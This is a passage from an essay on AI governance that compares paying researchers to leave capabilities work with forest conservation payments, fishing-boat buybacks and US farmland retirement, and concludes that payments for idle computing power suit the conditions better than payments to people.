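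The trial provides less evidence on whether the benefit lasted. The difference of 4.9 percentage points was measured while owners were still being paid. At the rate of loss in the other villages, clearing that much forest would take about 13 months. If owners went back to their old habits when the money stopped, two years of payments would have delayed deforestation by about that long. If they hurried to cut the trees they had saved, the delay would gradually disappear. The team accounted for this in its estimate of the benefits by valuing the carbon emissions as delayed rather than permanently prevented.

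The absence of displacement in Uganda is a poor guide to how often AI companies would replace researchers who were paid to leave. A company can give a departing researcher's computers, project and salary to somebody else, whereas nobody else gains the right to cut a Ugandan owner's trees when the owner stops cutting them.

### Fishing boats

Governments often buy fishing boats or licences when a fleet has grown too large for the stock of fish. A common criticism is that the fleet grows back, because the remaining boats get better catches, which attract new boats. In *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries*, Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005) extend this criticism with a model in which people who expect a buyback buy more boats than they otherwise would, because they may later be able to sell them to the government.

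As a simplified example, suppose a boat costs $1 million and earns lifetime profits worth $2 million minus $10,000 for every boat in the fleet. People add boats until there are 100, when the profits only just cover the cost. If they expect a future buyback to add an average of $200,000 to the value of owning a boat, they keep adding boats until there are 120. If the government then buys 20, the fleet has the same 100 boats it would have had without the scheme, but the government has spent public money and 120 boats have been fishing in the meantime.

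The government could avoid this by promising never to hold a buyback, but owners have little reason to believe the promise, because buying boats will look sensible once the fleet is too large and the fish are running out. Economists call this a time consistency problem. *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative*, by Clark, Munro and colleagues, considers whether individual transferable quotas would solve it. Under these quotas, each owner has a share of the permitted catch to use or sell, and so has less reason to race for fish with a bigger boat. The paper concludes that quotas can't be relied on to remove the problem completely.

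Fishery buybacks have had several of these problems. In some fisheries, people sold their boats and came back when conditions improved. The prospect of a buyback has also encouraged some owners to keep unused permits. When governments targeted the most active boats, other owners had a reason to fish more beforehand to qualify, while those who had already cut back got nothing. In Norway, boat owners were planning to pay for a buyback themselves but dropped the plan when they learned that the government was willing to use public money.

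The Norwegian case suggests a danger for AI even without newcomers. Anthropic paid for its own six-week delay in training. If a donor became known for compensating companies that pause, the next company might wait for an offer rather than pause at its own expense. Payments based on a researcher's past influence could likewise reward people for doing more capabilities research now, and would give nothing to those who had already left for reasons of conscience.

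Buybacks sometimes work. *Buybacks in Fisheries*, a document from the IATTC, the commission that manages tuna fishing in the eastern Pacific, says the long-run gains depend on whether managers can stop owners from replacing the boats or adding new ones. A government can do this by refusing to issue licences and scrapping the boats it buys. A donor can't license AI researchers, and researchers who take the money keep the skills that made them worth paying.

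### Farmland

The US Conservation Reserve Program pays farmers about $2 billion a year to take cropland out of use under contracts of 10 to 15 years. Economists have argued for decades about how much other land farmers plough as a result, an effect they call slippage. It could happen because a smaller harvest raises crop prices, which makes it profitable to plough more pasture. A farmer who has retired one field might also use the spare machinery and labour on another.

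Wu (2000), in *Slippage Effects of The Conservation Reserve Program*, estimated that for every 100 acres retired in the central United States, farmers converted 20 acres of other land to crops. The new cropland cancelled out only 9% of the programme's reduction in water erosion and 14% of its reduction in wind erosion, which implies that it eroded about half to two-thirds as much per acre as the retired land had.

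Roberts and Bucholtz (2005), in *Slippage in the Conservation Reserve Program or Spurious Correlation*, doubted that the programme had caused any of this, because farmers choose whether to enrol. In an area with poor soil, for example, farmers might retire a lot of land and also switch often between crops and pasture, so the two would be correlated even if the payments had no effect. They also argued that comparing places with more and less retired land, as Wu did, can't show how much extra ploughing higher crop prices caused, because prices rise for farmers everywhere. They reproduced Wu's result, but after correcting for these and other problems as well as they could, they found "no convincing evidence of slippage".

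Wu (2005), in *Slippage Effects of the Conservation Reserve Program*, replied that Roberts and Bucholtz's main objection didn't fit the programme's rules or the data, and that a statistical test had found no sign of the problem. In a rejoinder, Roberts and Bucholtz pointed out that the test relied on how easily the soil erodes. They thought this was probably related to other influences on farmers' choices, in which case the test couldn't show whether the problem existed.

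*Evaluation of the Conservation Reserve Program*, a later study, followed individual farms instead of comparing areas. Using records from the US agricultural census, it found that the average farmer who enrolled part of a farm converted 25% of its uncropped land to crops. This can't be compared directly with Wu's 20 acres because it is a share of the land available for conversion, not of the land retired. At that rate, a farmer who retired 100 acres and had 40 acres of pasture would plough 10 acres of the pasture. So farmers probably do plough some extra land, but the national total is uncertain.

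Economists couldn't agree whether the farmland programme's replacement rate was 20% or close to zero, even though the programme is enormous and has run for decades, and the government keeps detailed records of what farmers grow. A donor who paid a few hundred AI researchers at secretive companies to stop would have much less chance of finding out how many the companies had replaced.

The rate in AI is also probably far higher than 20%. A company that loses a researcher has a vacancy to fill, unlike a farmer who retires a field. If fewer people are willing to do capabilities research, companies can raise wages, just as scarcer crops raise prices, and higher wages attract people from other parts of the software industry.

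Wu's figures show that the land farmers brought into use caused less erosion per acre than the land they retired. Replacement researchers may similarly be less productive than the people they replace, which would work in the donor's favour. In the earlier example of 100 payments of $1 million, suppose the 56 people whom companies hire as replacements are only 60% as productive as those who left. The field then loses the equivalent of about 36 researchers instead of 14, and the cost per researcher lost falls from $7.1 million to about $2.7 million. By the earlier comparison, the same money would still do about 15 times as much good if spent on safety research.

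### When such payments work

Paying people to stop an activity tends to work when the payer can see the activity, new people can't easily take it up, and the money depends on continued compliance. The four cases meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Case | Can the payer see the activity? | Is entry limited? | Does payment depend on continued compliance? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons scientists | Only during funded projects | Partly, since few people had Soviet-era experience | Yes for project work, but scientists could do other weapons research | Grant recipients about half as willing to work for hostile states |
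| Ugandan forests | Yes, by satellite | Yes, since the land already has owners | Yes, with yearly payments | Tree loss roughly halved over two years |
| Fishing boats | Mostly, though it is harder to see how intensively people fish | Only where governments restrict licences and catches | No, usually a single payment | Fleets often grew back |
| US farmland | Yes | No, since farmers can plough other land | Yes, for 10 to 15 years | Land retired, with disputed slippage |

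AI research is hard to monitor because people can read, discuss ideas and write code at home. The weapons programmes show that a payer may learn little even with auditors and signed agreements. GAO found that in 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists on US-funded projects spent 100 days or fewer on them. The agreements didn't stop Russian scientists from doing nuclear weapons research for their institutes during the rest of the year. Auditors could look only at records of the funded work and had to give 20 to 35 days' notice before a visit. A scheme that hired AI researchers for three months, or for half of each week, would have the same weakness.

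Entry is even harder to control. Universities all over the world train people who could do capabilities research, and no government issues a limited number of licences for it. A company can start another thousand AI agents without hiring anyone. Far fewer people have led the training of a frontier model, so a donor who wanted to limit entry would have to concentrate on them. But they are also the highest paid, and their deputies have usually learned enough to take over.

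Continued compliance is the easiest condition to copy, because a donor could pay monthly and stop as soon as a recipient returned to an AI company. It is harder to know what happens when the donor runs out of money. Paying a researcher may work better here than paying a forest owner, who can still cut down the trees after two years of payments. A researcher who has spent two years away from AI has missed a great deal, and may be less useful to an employer or have settled into another career. The effect on the researcher could therefore outlast the payments, though the effect on the field might not, because the company has had two years to train someone else.

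Computing power fits the conditions better than people do. Large data centres are hard to hide, only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and a donor could pay by the week for as long as the machines stood idle. But at the rate Anthropic was spending in the second quarter of 2026, covering half of its computing and infrastructure costs for six weeks would cost a donor about $1.3 billion, or roughly 70% of what the main private funders expect to give to AI safety this year. The donor would also have to stop Anthropic from renting other machines and its competitors from buying more. A government could impose those limits by law without paying for the idle chips, much as fisheries managers can refuse a licence.
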